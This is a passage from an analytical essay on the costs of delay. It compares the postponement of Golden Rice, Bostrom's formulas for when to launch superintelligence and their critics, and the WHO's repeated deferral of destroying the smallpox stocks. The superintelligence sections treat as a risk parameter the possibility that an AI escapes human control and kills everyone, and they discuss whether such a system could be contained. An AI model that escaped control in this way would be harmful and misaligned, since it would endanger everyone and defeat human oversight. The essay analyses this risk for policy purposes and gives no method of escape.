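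The health figures come from a simpler comparison. Introducing the rice in 2002 would have saved 5.57 million DALYs, and introducing it in 2012 would save 4.14 million, both discounted to 2002. The difference is the study's 1.4 million life years lost, which include years of illness as well as years lost to early death. Without discounting, the loss is 2.04 million, or ten times an annual saving of 204,000. That calculation assumes farmers adopt the seed immediately, although it spreads gradually in the study's own model.

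### How much rests on the assumptions

The annual saving comes from *Can genetic engineering for the poor pay off?* (Stein, Sachdev and Qaim, 2006), which estimated the benefits for India before anyone had grown the crop there. It put the yearly burden of vitamin A deficiency at 2.3 million DALYs. Golden Rice would remove 59.4 per cent of that burden if people ate it widely, and 8.8 per cent if they ate it less often and the grains contained less provitamin A. Wesseler and Zilberman use the pessimistic case; the optimistic one would raise their threshold from 1.7 to 11.6 billion dollars.

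This is a cautious choice, but both cases assume that the rice reaches people and that they eat it. *Genetic engineering for the poor* (2008), the published version of the Indian study, makes the larger benefit conditional on "broad public support", which the opponents were contesting. Consumers may also want more than assurances about safety. Researchers at Mapúa University surveyed 333 Filipino adults, and ISAAA's *Building Public Trust and Improving Market Access Could Strengthen Golden Rice Acceptance* (2026) reports that reliable information and confidence in finding the rice in shops most increased their willingness to eat it. The survey measured intentions, so it can't show how many would keep buying it.

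The result also depends on how soon the government expects to learn more. If it expected an answer in two years instead of ten, a perceived cost of about 1.46 billion would be enough to justify waiting. If it expected to learn nothing, the perceived cost would have to exceed 2.76 billion. Wesseler and Zilberman conclude that opponents gain most by raising new doubts, even unfounded ones, shortly before a decision, but the same arithmetic applies to well-founded doubts.

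The weakest assumption is that the government was choosing to wait. The perceived cost of 199 million a year is whatever amount would explain the delay, so if the delay had another cause, the figure measures nothing.

### Breeding problems or activists

In *Disembedding Grain* (2017), the anthropologist Glenn Davis Stone and the development researcher Dominic Glover found little support for the claim that activists caused the delay, and pointed out that the rice had not done well enough in the breeders' own test plots. *Bringing a Superfood Down to Earth*, an essay on a Washington University website, explains that the grains on the cover of *Time* in 2000 came from a laboratory plant that was not adapted to farming anywhere. Breeders had to transfer the trait into varieties that Asian farmers would grow.

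That took years, and the early results were poor. IRRI, the international rice institute that worked with PhilRice, reported in 2014 that its leading candidate yielded less than local varieties. In India, Haritha Bollinedi and colleagues crossed the same version of the trait into Swarna, a popular variety, and got dwarfed plants with pale leaves and far less grain. They reported in 2017 that the inserted genes had disrupted a native gene that transports a growth hormone. The version that the Philippines later approved has its insertion elsewhere in the genome.

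Activists destroyed a Philippine test field in 2013, but the loss of one field cannot explain a decade of delay. Supporters of the crop argue more convincingly that regulation slowed the breeding itself. Regulators approve each gene insertion separately, so breeders had to settle on one early and lost years when it proved faulty. Wesseler and Zilberman add that regulators wanted the antibiotic-resistance genes used in the laboratory removed, which also took substantial time. In *Golden Rice* (2017), a short reply to critics, they maintained that misguided regulation had caused the loss of millions of healthy life years.

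Each side is probably right about part of the period. For 2002 to 2012, the decade Wesseler and Zilberman studied, the case against the opponents is weak because no Indian variety was ready. By their arithmetic, if a usable variety could have appeared only in 2007, about 760,000 DALYs would have been lost in the five years' delay to 2012. If none could have appeared before 2012, the opposition would have caused no loss in that decade. Since April 2024, the opponents have clearly been the cause of the delay, because a court in the Philippines stopped an approved variety at their request.

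abiolvera's *Golden Rice Delay Dashboard*, an unreviewed personal estimate, puts the lives lost to the delay from 2006 to 2024 at 79,000 in India but only 1,790 in the Philippines. It assumes that these countries would have adopted the rice between 2006 and 2013, so its totals depend on the disputed question of when the rice was ready.

### Supplements and seed

Critics also deny that children had to go without vitamin A in the meantime. Paul, Steinbrecher and colleagues (2003) called the rice a diversion from cheap measures that could improve diets almost at once, and added that intensive rice growing had destroyed mixed farms that supplied other foods, such as fish. Governments can also hand out vitamin A capsules. Stein and colleagues found that Golden Rice would save a DALY for 3 to 19 dollars, less than India's supplement programme, but they proposed using it alongside other measures.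 Wesseler and Zilberman reply that the alternatives had existed for years without solving the problem. The dashboard's estimate of the lives Golden Rice could save each year falls after 2021, because economic growth and supplements are reducing the deficiency. The option to introduce the rice is therefore losing value while governments wait.

MASIPAG's objections go beyond safety. Davao Today's *MASIPAG flags biosafety concerns over approval of iron-zinc enriched rice* quotes the network's Kenneth Cagula, who fears that corporate seed will replace traditional varieties and draw small farmers into debt. The network blames malnutrition on poverty, rising prices and falling real wages, and wants governments to address those instead. Golden Rice is a poor example of corporate seed, because public institutes bred the Philippine variety and the licence lets poor farmers save and replant it without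 royalties. But it could still make it easier to introduce other crops on worse terms. Wesseler and Zilberman mention the argument that a ban on all engineered food crops might keep out the more dangerous ones at little loss, but reject it because they see no demonstrated damage.

Contamination is the part of the objection that most resembles the dam in the valley. Rice mostly pollinates itself, so the new genes would spread slowly through pollen, but farmers swap and store seed, and Golden Rice would be hard to recall once it had mixed with theirs. Growers of traditional or organic rice might lose buyers for good, though the yellow colour would help people spot stray grains after milling. This loss is real but narrow, and it seems unlikely to approach 3.4 billion dollars in India.

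### What people learned while they waited

Option value depends on learning, so the delay should be judged partly by what people learned during it. Wesseler and Zilberman's model assumes that information arrives at a steady rate whether or not anyone looks for it. In reality, it came from breeders, who found and replaced a faulty insertion, and from several regulators, who completed food-safety reviews. If India had approved the faulty version early, farmers would have had a poor crop, but they could have gone back to their old seed the next season. The breeders were also doing their work to make the rice usable, and would have done it without any official postponement.

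Evidence about nutrition is thinner. Guangwen Tang and colleagues fed the rice to Chinese schoolchildren and reported in 2012 that about half a cup would supply some 60 per cent of a child's recommended daily vitamin A. The journal retracted the paper in 2015 because the researchers could not show that they had obtained proper ethical approval and consent, not because the data were faulty. The episode damaged trust in the project.

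Nobody has established whether the rice reduces vitamin A deficiency in communities that grow and eat it. Finding out would take what Fisher and Hanemann call dependent learning, such as limited cultivation in one province with health checks before and after. The Court of Appeals asked for proof of safety but, according to the news agency, also stopped field testing, which is one way to produce that proof. Waiting on those terms would produce little learning, so by the model's logic it is worth hardly more than a refusal.

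More evidence would not satisfy everyone, because a feeding trial cannot settle who should control seed or whether governments should tackle poverty first. For people who oppose the rice on those grounds, postponement is a good outcome in itself, as it was for the villager who held the valley sacred.

### Who waited and who paid

Wesseler and Zilberman put all the costs and benefits into a single account belonging to the Indian government. This makes the threshold easier to find but hides who bears the losses. Most of the health loss falls on children under six, and the expected wait for information is ten years. On average, every child under six at the start will have passed that age before the information arrives, as will many of those born during the wait. Waiting may lead to a better decision, but that decision can help only later children, and a child who goes blind in the third year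 has a permanent loss.

Postponement is irreversible for a child permanently harmed by vitamin A deficiency in the meantime, even though the government can still approve the rice later. While a court, a ministry or a campaign group keeps its options open, families who might have bought the rice lose each year in which they could have done so. Postponement therefore isn't neutral in its effects. Release would not have been neutral either, because growers of traditional rice would carry the risk of contamination, and many of them have no child who needs the vitamin.

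The reasons for waiting may still be neutral. People who disagree about biotechnology could agree to postpone approval for a fixed time to answer a specific question. But they would have to weigh the harm to children against keeping the option open, and the obvious way to reduce that harm is to pay for vitamin A capsules and deliver them to those children during the delay.

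## When to build superintelligence: the cost of delay in competing models

Golden Rice could help only people who lack vitamin A, but superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people at almost every intellectual task, could affect everyone alive. It might cure most diseases and halt ageing, or it might escape human control and kill everyone. If it would halt ageing, everyone who dies while governments hold it back is worse off because of the delay. Philosophers and economists have tried to calculate how long a delay could be justified. Their answers range from no time at all to millions of years, mostly because they disagree about whose lives count and how people find out whether the technology is safe.

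### Two calculations by Nick Bostrom

In *Astronomical Waste*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003) estimated what humanity loses by delaying the settlement of other star systems. He took an impersonal view, which counts possible future people as well as those who exist or will exist anyway. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours, has about 10¹³ stars. If each could support ten billion people, humanity would lose more than ten trillion potential lives for every second of delay.

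Although delaying space settlement wastes resources, Bostrom concluded that lowering the risk of existential catastrophe by one percentage point is worth a delay of over 10 million years. Extinction would rule out settlement permanently, whereas any delay that people could cause would last for years or decades, a tiny fraction of the billions of years that galaxies last. If the resources lasted a billion years, a delay of 10 million years would waste one per cent of them, which is also the expected loss from a one per cent chance of losing everything. The argument requires a view on which the value of lives keeps adding up however many there are, and distant lives aren't heavily discounted.

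In the same article, Bostrom briefly considers a person-affecting view, which counts only people who exist or will exist anyway. On that view, extinction is bad because it cuts short the lives of existing people, and they can enjoy a distant future only if new medicine arrives in time to keep them alive. Bostrom concludes that someone who holds this view has to weigh the risk of dying of old age against the risk of dying in a catastrophe.

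Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) weighs the risk of launching superintelligence against the deaths that would occur without it. He compares humanity to a heart patient choosing between a dangerous operation and a fatal disease. The average person alive today has about 40 years left. If superintelligence kept everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, the average would be about 1,400 years. If x is the probability that launching it kills everyone at once, launching now gives a longer life expectancy than never launching when (1 − x) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which is true for x up to about 97 per cent.

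That threshold depends on how many years of life superintelligence would add. If it added only 20, so that people could expect 60 years instead of 40, the highest tolerable risk would be one in three.

The two calculations are compatible because they concern different populations. In the first, postponement preserves nearly everything because humanity can still launch later. In the second, a person who dies during the wait loses the option permanently, even if humanity still has it.

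### The timing formula

A choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it leaves out the option of launching later, when the technology is safer. Bostrom's first timing model uses four quantities. m₀ is the yearly death rate before launch, which he sets at 1/40 (0.025), and m₁ is the rate after a successful launch, 1/1,400 (about 0.000714). p₀ is the probability that a launch today would kill everyone, and r is the rate at which safety work reduces that probability. If the risk falls by a fraction g every year, r = −ln(1 − g), so a fall of 20 per cent a year gives r = 0.223.

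The expected remaining life of a person, if the launch happens after t years, is

E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t))/m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − p₀e^(−rt))/m₁

The first term counts the years lived during the wait. The second multiplies the chance of living until the launch by the chance that it goes well and by the 1,400 years that follow. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best time to launch:

t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)]

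If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, waiting does not help and t* is zero.

Suppose a launch today would carry a 50 per cent risk and safety work cuts the risk by 20 per cent a year. The bracketed term is 0.5 × 0.248/0.0243, or about 5.1. Dividing its logarithm, 1.63, by 0.223 gives a wait of about 7.3 years. With a starting risk of 5 per cent, the term is about 0.51 and its logarithm is negative, so the best course is to launch immediately.

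Rearranging the formula shows that waiting increases expected life only while the risk exceeds (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r), here about 9.8 per cent. Above that level, another year of safety work saves more expected life than another year of ordinary deaths takes away. The wait of 7.3 years brings the risk down from 50 to 9.8 per cent, and about one in six of the people alive at the start die in the meantime.

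The best wait is longest when safety progress is slow but not negligible. From a starting risk of 50 per cent, it is zero if the risk falls by 1 per cent a year, 9.4 years if it falls by 10 per cent and 1.7 years if it falls by 90 per cent. Waiting barely reduces the risk when safety research achieves almost nothing, and a short wait is enough when research moves very fast.

In this model, the planner knows the risk at every date from the start and waits because safety work reduces it. The gain from waiting is therefore not quasi-option value in Arrow and Fisher's sense, which comes from the chance of learning something that would change the plan.

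### Whose death rate goes into the formula

The yearly death rate of 2.5 per cent is much too high for the near future. Bostrom reports that 170,000 people die a day, which is about 0.8 per cent of the world's population a year. His model spreads deaths evenly over time, but most people with 40 years left will die towards the end of that period. The cost of a short delay depends on how many people die during it, so the actual rate gives a better estimate. The table applies the formula to different death rates, assuming the risk falls by 20 per cent a year.

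| Whose death rate | Deaths per year | Launch once the risk falls to | Wait from a 5% risk | Wait from a 50% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom's average person | 2.5% | 9.8% | none | 7.3 years |
| Everyone alive, at today's actual rate | 0.8% | 3.2% | 2.1 years | 12.4 years |
| Someone with 5 years left on average | 20% | 47% | none | 3 months |
| Someone with 60 years left on average | 1.7% | 6.7% | none | 9 years |

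The 12.4 years would shrink somewhat as today's population aged and its death rate rose. Even so, the change is large enough to turn an immediate launch into a two-year wait when the starting risk is 5 per cent.

The last two rows show why old and sick people have an interest in an early launch. Someone who expects to live five more years will probably miss a launch that is nine years away, however safe it is by then. A healthy 20-year-old can wait while others do the safety work. Bostrom argues that poor and miserable people have a further reason to want an early launch, since they would lose less if it went wrong and gain more if it went well. He also finds that the average person in a poor country has fewer years left, because the younger population there does not fully offset the shorter lives.

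Many policy analysts are prioritarians, who give extra weight to benefits for people who are badly off. Bostrom argues that this view calls for an earlier launch than his formula gives, although he does not calculate how much earlier. Whether it does depends on who counts as badly off. If it is the people with the fewest years left, benefits to the old count for more, which calls for an earlier launch. If a life is complete at about 70 and extra years add little, the old have already had their share and the young could lose theirs, which calls for a later launch.

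He rejects the idea of a complete life, because he thinks extra years seem worthless mainly when people would spend them ill and lonely. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, more than two-thirds of whom would trade at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health. The study shows that sick old people value their lives, but not how much they would value a thousand more years, and none of its questions involved risking anyone else's life.

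The argument about the poor relies on a weaker assumption, that the new medicine would reach them, just as the case for Golden Rice assumed that the rice would reach children with poor diets. Bostrom notes that the citizens of the leading country might benefit more than others, but he leaves such questions out of his analysis. A poor person who expected to wait decades for the medicine, while sharing the risk of extinction from the first day, would have a much weaker reason to want an early launch.

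### Discounting, caution and tests

So far a year of life in the distant future has counted as much as next year. Bostrom then adds three cumulative refinements. He discounts future years at 3 per cent, assumes that life after a successful launch is twice as good, and assumes that people are averse to risk, since few would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining years or killed them. The table assumes that the risk falls by 10 per cent a year. The waits come from his results, and the thresholds follow from his assumptions.

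| What the calculation includes | Launching now beats never up to a risk of | Wait from 20% | Wait from 50% | Wait from 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life only | 97% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| Also a 3% discount rate | 44% | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
| Also a life twice as good | 72% | none | 6.7 years | 11.1 years |
| Also aversion to risk | 61% | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |

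Discounting sharply lowers the threshold. At 3 per cent a year, a life expectancy of 1,400 years is worth only about 33 years of present life, and one of 40 years is worth about 18. The 97 per cent threshold therefore depends on treating a year in the thirteenth century of a person's life as no less valuable than a year in the coming decade. Discounting has a smaller effect on the best launch date, which depends mainly on the pace of safety progress when that progress is reasonably quick.

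If life after the launch is much better, a higher discount rate can instead shorten the wait, because an impatient person wants the improvement sooner. Even then, some risks are not worth taking immediately. Waiting still makes sense while safety work raises the chance of reaching that future at a faster rate than deaths and discounting reduce its value.

With all three refinements, the best policy for a planner who starts from a 50 per cent risk that everyone dies is to wait 8.4 years and then launch at a risk of about 21 per cent.

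Safety work is unlikely to proceed at a steady rate. Before AGI is built, researchers can study only its predecessors. Once it exists, they can examine the real system under controlled conditions, and Bostrom expects a burst of progress that fades as they solve the easier problems. In one version of the model, the risk falls at a rate of 70 per cent a year for about four months, then 25 per cent a year for a year, then more slowly. Across eight scenarios with a starting risk of 50 per cent, the recommended pause after AGI ranges from 3.6 months to 4.1 years.

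If the planner can also speed up the building of AGI, it is often best to do so. Suppose AGI would otherwise arrive in five years, the starting risk is 50 per cent, and safety work before AGI arrives cuts the risk by only 5 per cent a year. The best plan is then to build AGI immediately and pause for 1.3 years. Bostrom calls this "swift to harbor, slow to berth". It works only if someone can still impose the pause at the end. A developer whose rivals are a few weeks behind may have the right to pause but no practical ability to do so, much like Tran's hospital committee.

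His model of safety testing comes closest to the logic of option value. The planner does not know how dangerous the system is and treats seven levels of risk, from 1 to 99 per cent, as equally likely. The system is tested each time safety work has cut the risk by a fifth, and it fails with a probability equal to its current risk. Before the first test, the planner's average estimate of the risk is 40 per cent. A pass lowers it to about 24 per cent and a failure raises it to about 64. The planner therefore follows a rule instead of setting a fixed date, launching early after a run of passes and late after a run of failures.

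In Bostrom's results, using tests to decide when to launch is only slightly better than a fixed pause, partly because he assumes the tests are infrequent and fairly insensitive. He also notes that testing is useful only if those in charge can and will act on the results. A firm that would launch regardless of the result has no option to preserve, so the test's information has no value to it.

All these versions assume that superintelligence is the main route to a much longer life. If doctors found another way to slow ageing, far fewer people would die during a delay, and Bostrom accepts that a wait of 50 years might then be reasonable. Longevity research that doesn't need superintelligence therefore reduces the harm that waiting does to existing people, just as vitamin A capsules reduce the harm of postponing Golden Rice.

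### The objections

One objection starts from a footnote in which Bostrom says that the risk can also stand for the share of humanity that a launch would kill. A launch certain to kill 97 per cent of people and give the other 3 per cent a life expectancy of 1,400 years would yield an average of 42 years, more than the present 40. The simple comparison therefore favours this launch, though most people would find it monstrous. But the surviving 3 per cent could have descendants, whereas Bostrom's original gamble has a 97 per cent chance of leaving nobody. Anyone who cares at all about future generations should therefore prefer the certain launch to the gamble, so if that launch is monstrous, the gamble seems worse.

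He replies that the simple comparison shows only what would raise life expectancy, not what would be acceptable, and that his later models include some of what it leaves out. He also thinks that deliberately killing people may differ morally from letting a technology develop, even if the expected results are the same, and that some people care about equal outcomes as well as equal chances.

These points are fair, but they rely on moral considerations that the models leave out. The distinction between killing and allowing a risk is also doubtful here, since a company that launches a system with a known 20 per cent chance of killing everyone is doing more than allowing a risk. The objection also applies to the refined models, which still lead to launches at such risks.

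Leaving out future people matters just as much. In the first model, the risk starts at 50 per cent and falls by 20 per cent a year, and the best wait is 7.3 years. If humanity's survival, apart from its effect on people now alive, is worth as much as all the extra centuries those people could enjoy, the best wait rises to about 10.8 years. If it is worth a hundred times as much, the best wait is about 31 years, and on the view of the 2003 article humanity's survival would be worth far more than that. This also affects people who are not longtermists, because many people alive today want humanity to continue after them, and those wishes are among the interests of existing people.

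The mathematician Häggström's main complaint in *Full speed ahead!* is that Bostrom's analysis reduces people to their expected wellbeing and ignores most of what they want. He suspects that ordinary people, if asked what risk of extinction in 2030 they would accept for the chance to live to 1,000, would reject even one per cent as absurd. Bostrom does discuss people's concern for others, but he finds that grandparents who would prefer a later launch for their grandchildren's sake roughly cancel out young people who would prefer an earlier one for their grandparents' sake. His calculation covers only people who are alive now.

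Häggström also objects that the paper never mentions consent. He concedes that requiring everyone to agree would amount to a ban, but asks for the agreement of at least a solid majority of the world's population. This objection does not depend on the models' figures. Even if an operation would lengthen a patient's life, a surgeon has no right to perform it without permission. Unlike with surgery, one person cannot decline the launch of superintelligence while others go ahead. Postponing it likewise overrides anyone who would have accepted the risk.

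In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom said he would not defend the person-affecting stance as correct, or as his own overall view. He sees it as one part of a more complicated ethics, worth examining separately, and compares it to a faction in a "moral parliament". On consent, he replied that one can analyse how a decision would affect various people without settling who should make it. The paper mentions several ways a pause could go wrong, and warns that its analysis "does not on its own imply support for any particular policy prescriptions".

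Häggström calls this a motte-and-bailey tactic, which means making a bold claim and retreating to a modest one when challenged. The charge of a deliberate tactic is unfair because Bostrom states his caveat explicitly, but Häggström has a point about how people use such papers. Clark (2026), a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, introduced the paper in his AI research newsletter, *Import AI 445*, with a headline saying that superintelligence could extend lives, "so we should go for it". The headline omits the assumption about whose lives count, which affects the result more than any parameter does.

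### Learning by waiting or learning by use

Economists have studied the same question for technologies that could do great harm without killing everyone. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman imagine an economy with many sectors, each of which can keep its old technology or adopt a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to be open to disastrous misuse, and if it does, some of the sectors that adopted it may be unable to return to the old one. The longer society goes without a disaster, the more confident it becomes that the danger is not real.

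Acemoglu and Lensman find that adoption should begin slowly and speed up as confidence in the technology grows. If the possible damage grows in proportion to the technology's productivity, a technology that improves faster should spread more slowly. Faster improvement raises the benefits of adoption, but it also raises the potential damage if a sector cannot reverse its adoption, so it becomes more valuable to learn about the risks before adopting. Firms left to themselves adopt too quickly because they do not bear all the damage.

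The case for delay assumes that people will grow more confident in the technology's safety over time, whether or not anyone uses it. Joshua Gans challenges this assumption in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024). If people discover harms mainly by using AI, holding it back delays the discovery as well as the benefits. Gans finds that this kind of learning generally favours faster adoption, especially if users can abandon the technology once a harm appears. Fisher and Hanemann called it dependent learning, using the example of an oil well.

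Suppose 100 hospitals could install an AI system for sorting emergency patients, and the system is equally likely to be sound or to have a hidden flaw. Each hospital that installs it gains 1 a year if it is sound and loses 3 if it is flawed, so installing it everywhere would mean an expected loss of 100 in the first year. If laboratory research will show within a year whether the system is flawed, all the hospitals should wait for the result. If only use can reveal the flaw, they gain nothing by waiting, while a one-year trial in five hospitals has an expected loss of 5 and an even chance of leading to gains of 100 a year across all 100 hospitals. The trial would be worth running even if those five hospitals could never remove a flawed system and so lost 15 a year between them.

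The trial works because its damage stays in five hospitals. If a flaw in one of them could harm all 100, limiting the trial would offer no protection. Gans's argument is thus strong for harms such as biased decisions or faulty advice, which appear in small numbers and which people can correct, but weak for superintelligence that might escape control, because people might not be able to recover from the first failure. Bostrom's model of study after AGI exists falls between the two cases. He assumes that researchers have to build the dangerous system to learn about it but need not release it, so his advice to build quickly depends on their being able to contain it while they study it.

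A government that delays a technology while other countries adopt it learns from their use rather than from waiting itself, and those countries' citizens bear the harm that produces the information. If every country waited, no such information would arrive. This problem does not come up in Acemoglu and Lensman's model, where the planner governs the whole economy and gets evidence from the passage of time alone.

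### Growth against the risk of extinction

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), Charles Jones asks how long a society should run a technology that makes it richer and might destroy it. In his basic example, each year that AI runs, it raises consumption by 10 per cent and carries a 1 per cent risk of extinction. Society can stop at any time, keep its gains and face no further risk from AI. It should continue until a year of life is worth 10 times a year's consumption, which is the growth rate divided by the yearly risk. Jones puts the present figure at about 6.

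The answer then depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to wellbeing, society should run AI for 40 years, by which time people consume about 55 times as much and the chance of extinction has reached one in three. If each doubling adds half as much as the one before, society should stop after about four and a half years, with consumption up by 57 per cent and a cumulative risk of about 4 per cent. Under the second assumption, even unlimited wealth tomorrow would justify at most a one-in-seven risk of extinction, because people who already live well gain little from more goods.

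As Bostrom notes, Jones finds that people should tolerate much greater risks if AI also reduces mortality. A third car is little compensation for risking death, but extra decades of life can offset the years people risk losing. This explains why Bostrom can reach thresholds far above those of an economist who counts only consumption. A planner who doubts that AI will extend life should therefore give little weight to Bostrom's figures and use Jones's shorter run instead.

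In Jones's basic example, waiting has no value in itself because the yearly risk stays at 1 per cent however long society prepares. Delaying the start would be worthwhile if a safety research programme could halve that risk, as long as the research could make progress before the technology was running. Jones also assumes that society can switch AI off on the chosen date and keep everything it has gained. After 40 years of rapid growth, most hospitals, firms and governments would probably depend on AI, and the ability to stop would be the hardest part of the plan to preserve.

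## The last smallpox stocks: how repeated postponement became a decision

The models of superintelligence assume that someone picks a date and can act on it. Since the early 1990s, governments have picked several dates for destroying the last known samples of the smallpox virus and have missed all of them. Asher (2026), in *6 forgotten smallpox samples have been found in a US lab*, gives an estimate of 300 million deaths from the disease in the twentieth century alone. The World Health Assembly, the yearly meeting of World Health Organization (WHO) member states, declared smallpox eradicated in 1980, after a worldwide vaccination campaign. Other laboratories gave up their samples, and the declared stocks of live virus, which scientists call variola, are now in two places: the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in Atlanta and the Russian state research centre VECTOR, near Novosibirsk.

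### From a destruction date to a review date

WHO first planned to destroy the stocks at the end of 1993, and then in June 1995. Kreeger's *Smallpox Extermination Proposal Stirs Scientists* reports that in September 1994, WHO's ten-member expert committee unanimously concluded that the danger of biological warfare or an accidental outbreak outweighed the benefits of research, especially as scientists had alternatives to live virus. Some scientists objected, and both dates passed. In 1996, the World Health Assembly chose 30 June 1999, subject to a final decision nearer the time.

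When that time came, the Assembly instead let the two laboratories keep the virus until 2002 at the latest, for research on antiviral drugs and better vaccines. This permission would have expired if members had done nothing. In May 2002, a few months after letters containing anthrax had killed five people in the United States and revived fears of bioterrorism, the Assembly removed the end date. Under the World Health Assembly's *Smallpox eradication* (2002), members would set a new date once research results allowed them to agree on one, and the laboratories would keep the virus if members did nothing.

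The table covers the Assembly's later sessions. Its sources are *Smallpox eradication* (2019), a report by WHO's Director-General, and news reports by Tanne (*World Health Assembly votes not to destroy smallpox virus*, 2005), Lim (*WHA AGREES ON “MAJOR REVIEW” OF SMALLPOX VIRUS RESEARCH*, 2007) and CIDRAP (2006), an infectious disease centre at the University of Minnesota.

| Year | What the Assembly did | Reason |
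|---|---|---|
| 2005 | Decided against destruction for the time being | Research on drugs and treatments continued |
| 2006 | Passed the matter to WHO's Executive Board | Members could not agree on a date |
| 2007 | Put off the decision until 2011 | A major review of the research in 2010 would help members agree |
| 2011 | Put off the decision until 2014 | Crucial research had to finish first |
| 2014 | Set no date | Members still disagreed |
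| 2016 | Put off the discussion until 2019 | Experts had to review which research needed live virus, now that laboratory synthesis had made destruction less final |
| 2019 | Set no date | Most of WHO's advisers still wanted live virus for work on antiviral drugs |
| 2024 | Endorsed keeping the virus | Preparing for smallpox and responding to mpox, a related disease |

In 2007 and 2011, the Assembly reaffirmed that the laboratories should destroy their stocks but postponed the date, so for years the stocks remained despite its stated policy. The policy changed in 2024, when the Assembly followed the unanimous advice of its expert committee on variola research. It plans its next review for 2029 "or sooner as needed", according to WHO's *Advisory Committee on Variola Virus Research (ACVVR)*.

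### What each side keeps open

The case for keeping the virus is mainly about drugs. Nobody has smallpox, so researchers test treatments on live variola in the laboratory and on related viruses in animals. According to Grant in *Researchers*, three scientists led by Inger Damon of the CDC, which holds the American stock, urged WHO in 2014 to delay destroying the virus because there was more research to do. Four years later, American regulators approved tecovirimat, the first smallpox treatment. Russia approved another antiviral, NIOCH-14, in 2022. WHO's 2019 report also lists new diagnostic tests and a better-tolerated vaccine.

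Some of this work has helped against mpox. According to WHO, 128 countries reported 124,753 confirmed cases and 272 deaths between 2022 and 2024. Member states told the 2024 Assembly that variola research had brought benefits in the mpox emergencies, but it is less clear how much of the benefit depended on live variola. The vaccines contain a related virus, and by 2018 most of WHO's advisers thought that developing safer ones didn't require live variola, beyond the studies already under way.

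Those who want the virus destroyed fear its escape, because it kills between a quarter and a third of the people it infects and many people have no immunity now that vaccination has stopped. The Moscow Times (2011) reported that Iran led the demand for immediate destruction that year, arguing that the stocks might fall into the wrong hands and that scientists could already make vaccines and drugs without them. WHO's inspectors have repeatedly found both laboratories secure, but *Smallpox eradication*, a comment by campaigners at the People's Health Movement for the 2024 Assembly, points out that the inspectors also keep suggesting improvements. In June 2014, staff at another American facility found 16 forgotten vials, six of which contained live virus. Supporters of destruction can cite the find as proof that laboratories lose track of samples, though their opponents can reply that destroying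 the declared stocks would not remove forgotten ones.

Only two states hold the virus. The others share the danger of an escape but have no direct say over the research. Vaccine supplies are also uneven. In 2019, WHO stored 2.8 million doses in Switzerland, and four countries had pledged another 27 million, out of an estimated 600 to 700 million worldwide. Countries with no supply of their own could therefore count on less than 5 per cent of the world's doses. WHO's advisers thought this might be enough, because only people at direct risk would be vaccinated.

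Each side can claim to be keeping something open. Retention allows further research and leaves the two governments free to destroy their samples later. Destruction protects the life people already have, without smallpox or routine vaccination against it. As long as nothing escapes, the stocks resemble the unflooded valley. But because the virus could escape, they also resemble the polluted lake, where leaving things alone risks the irreversible loss.

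Nobody knows how likely an escape is. If the chance were one in a thousand each year, the total chance over the thirty years between the 1999 date and the 2029 review would be about 3 per cent, ten times that of a single three-year extension. Members can reasonably extend step by step if they weigh the risk of each extension against what research in those years is likely to deliver. The mistake is to assume that an extension leaves the matter undecided and therefore carries no risk.

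### Research without a finish line

In the Arrow-Fisher-Henry model, waiting is worthwhile because new information may change the planner's choice. Smallpox research has produced far more than the court-ordered wait over Golden Rice, but its main products are drugs and tests. These are benefits of having the virus, just as fish are a benefit of having an unpolluted lake. They help members decide whether to keep the virus only if members have said which results would be enough to settle the question.

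The World Health Assembly never set a new date for destroying the stocks. Its 2011 decision called for one when research "crucial to an improved public health response" allowed it. In 2018, most of the advisory committee wanted live virus for antiviral research and stressed the importance of a second drug that worked differently from tecovirimat. American regulators approved such a drug, brincidofovir, in 2021. But according to a WHO paper for the January 2024 Executive Board meeting, the committee still considered live virus essential and did not expect further antivirals to be developed quickly. In November 2024, it recommended continuing the research, after noting that resistance to tecovirimat had emerged in rare cases among patients who needed prolonged treatment.

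These are reasonable concerns. Brincidofovir can be toxic, and a drug that fails in a few mpox patients might fail in a smallpox outbreak. But no set of drugs will ever be complete, and extending the research to mpox, which is still spreading, meant it would take longer to finish. A government that wanted to destroy the virus as soon as the essential work was done would have to name the drug, test or vaccine that would complete that work.

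### Would anyone bring the virus back?

Repeated postponement may also have a psychological cause. *The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) defines status quo bias as an irrational preference for an option because it preserves the present state of affairs. In one experiment it describes, students received either a mug or a chocolate bar at random and could then swap. About 90 per cent kept what they had, although random distribution should have given about half of them the gift they liked less. The students might have grown fond of their gifts, as Bostrom and Ord admit. That explanation fits less well with a survey of Californian electricity customers, who chose among six combinations of price and reliability. Among customers with reliable service, 60.2 per cent chose the combination they already had and 5.7 per cent chose the cheaper, less reliable one. Among those with the less reliable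 service, 58.3 per cent chose to keep it and 5.8 per cent chose the more reliable one.

Bostrom and Ord's test for the bias applies to anything that can go up or down. They ask people who think an increase would have bad results whether a decrease would have good ones. Anyone who thinks both would be bad should explain why the present level happens to be the best, since very few levels can be better than those just above and just below them. Bostrom and Ord direct the test at people who oppose a safe way of raising human intelligence but would also oppose lowering it.

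The reversal test does not apply directly to the smallpox stocks, because governments either keep them or destroy them. Clarke (2016), in *The reversal test, status quo bias, and opposition to human cognitive enhancement*, argues that the test is useful in fewer circumstances than Bostrom and Ord recognise. But it can be applied to the number of laboratories that may hold the virus, which can go up or down. The United States and Russia would presumably refuse if a third country asked to hold it, and they also refuse to reduce the number to zero. They can argue that each laboratory is a backup for the other and that a third would add to the risk of escape. These reasons do not explain why the two should be American and Russian, which is a legacy of the Cold War.

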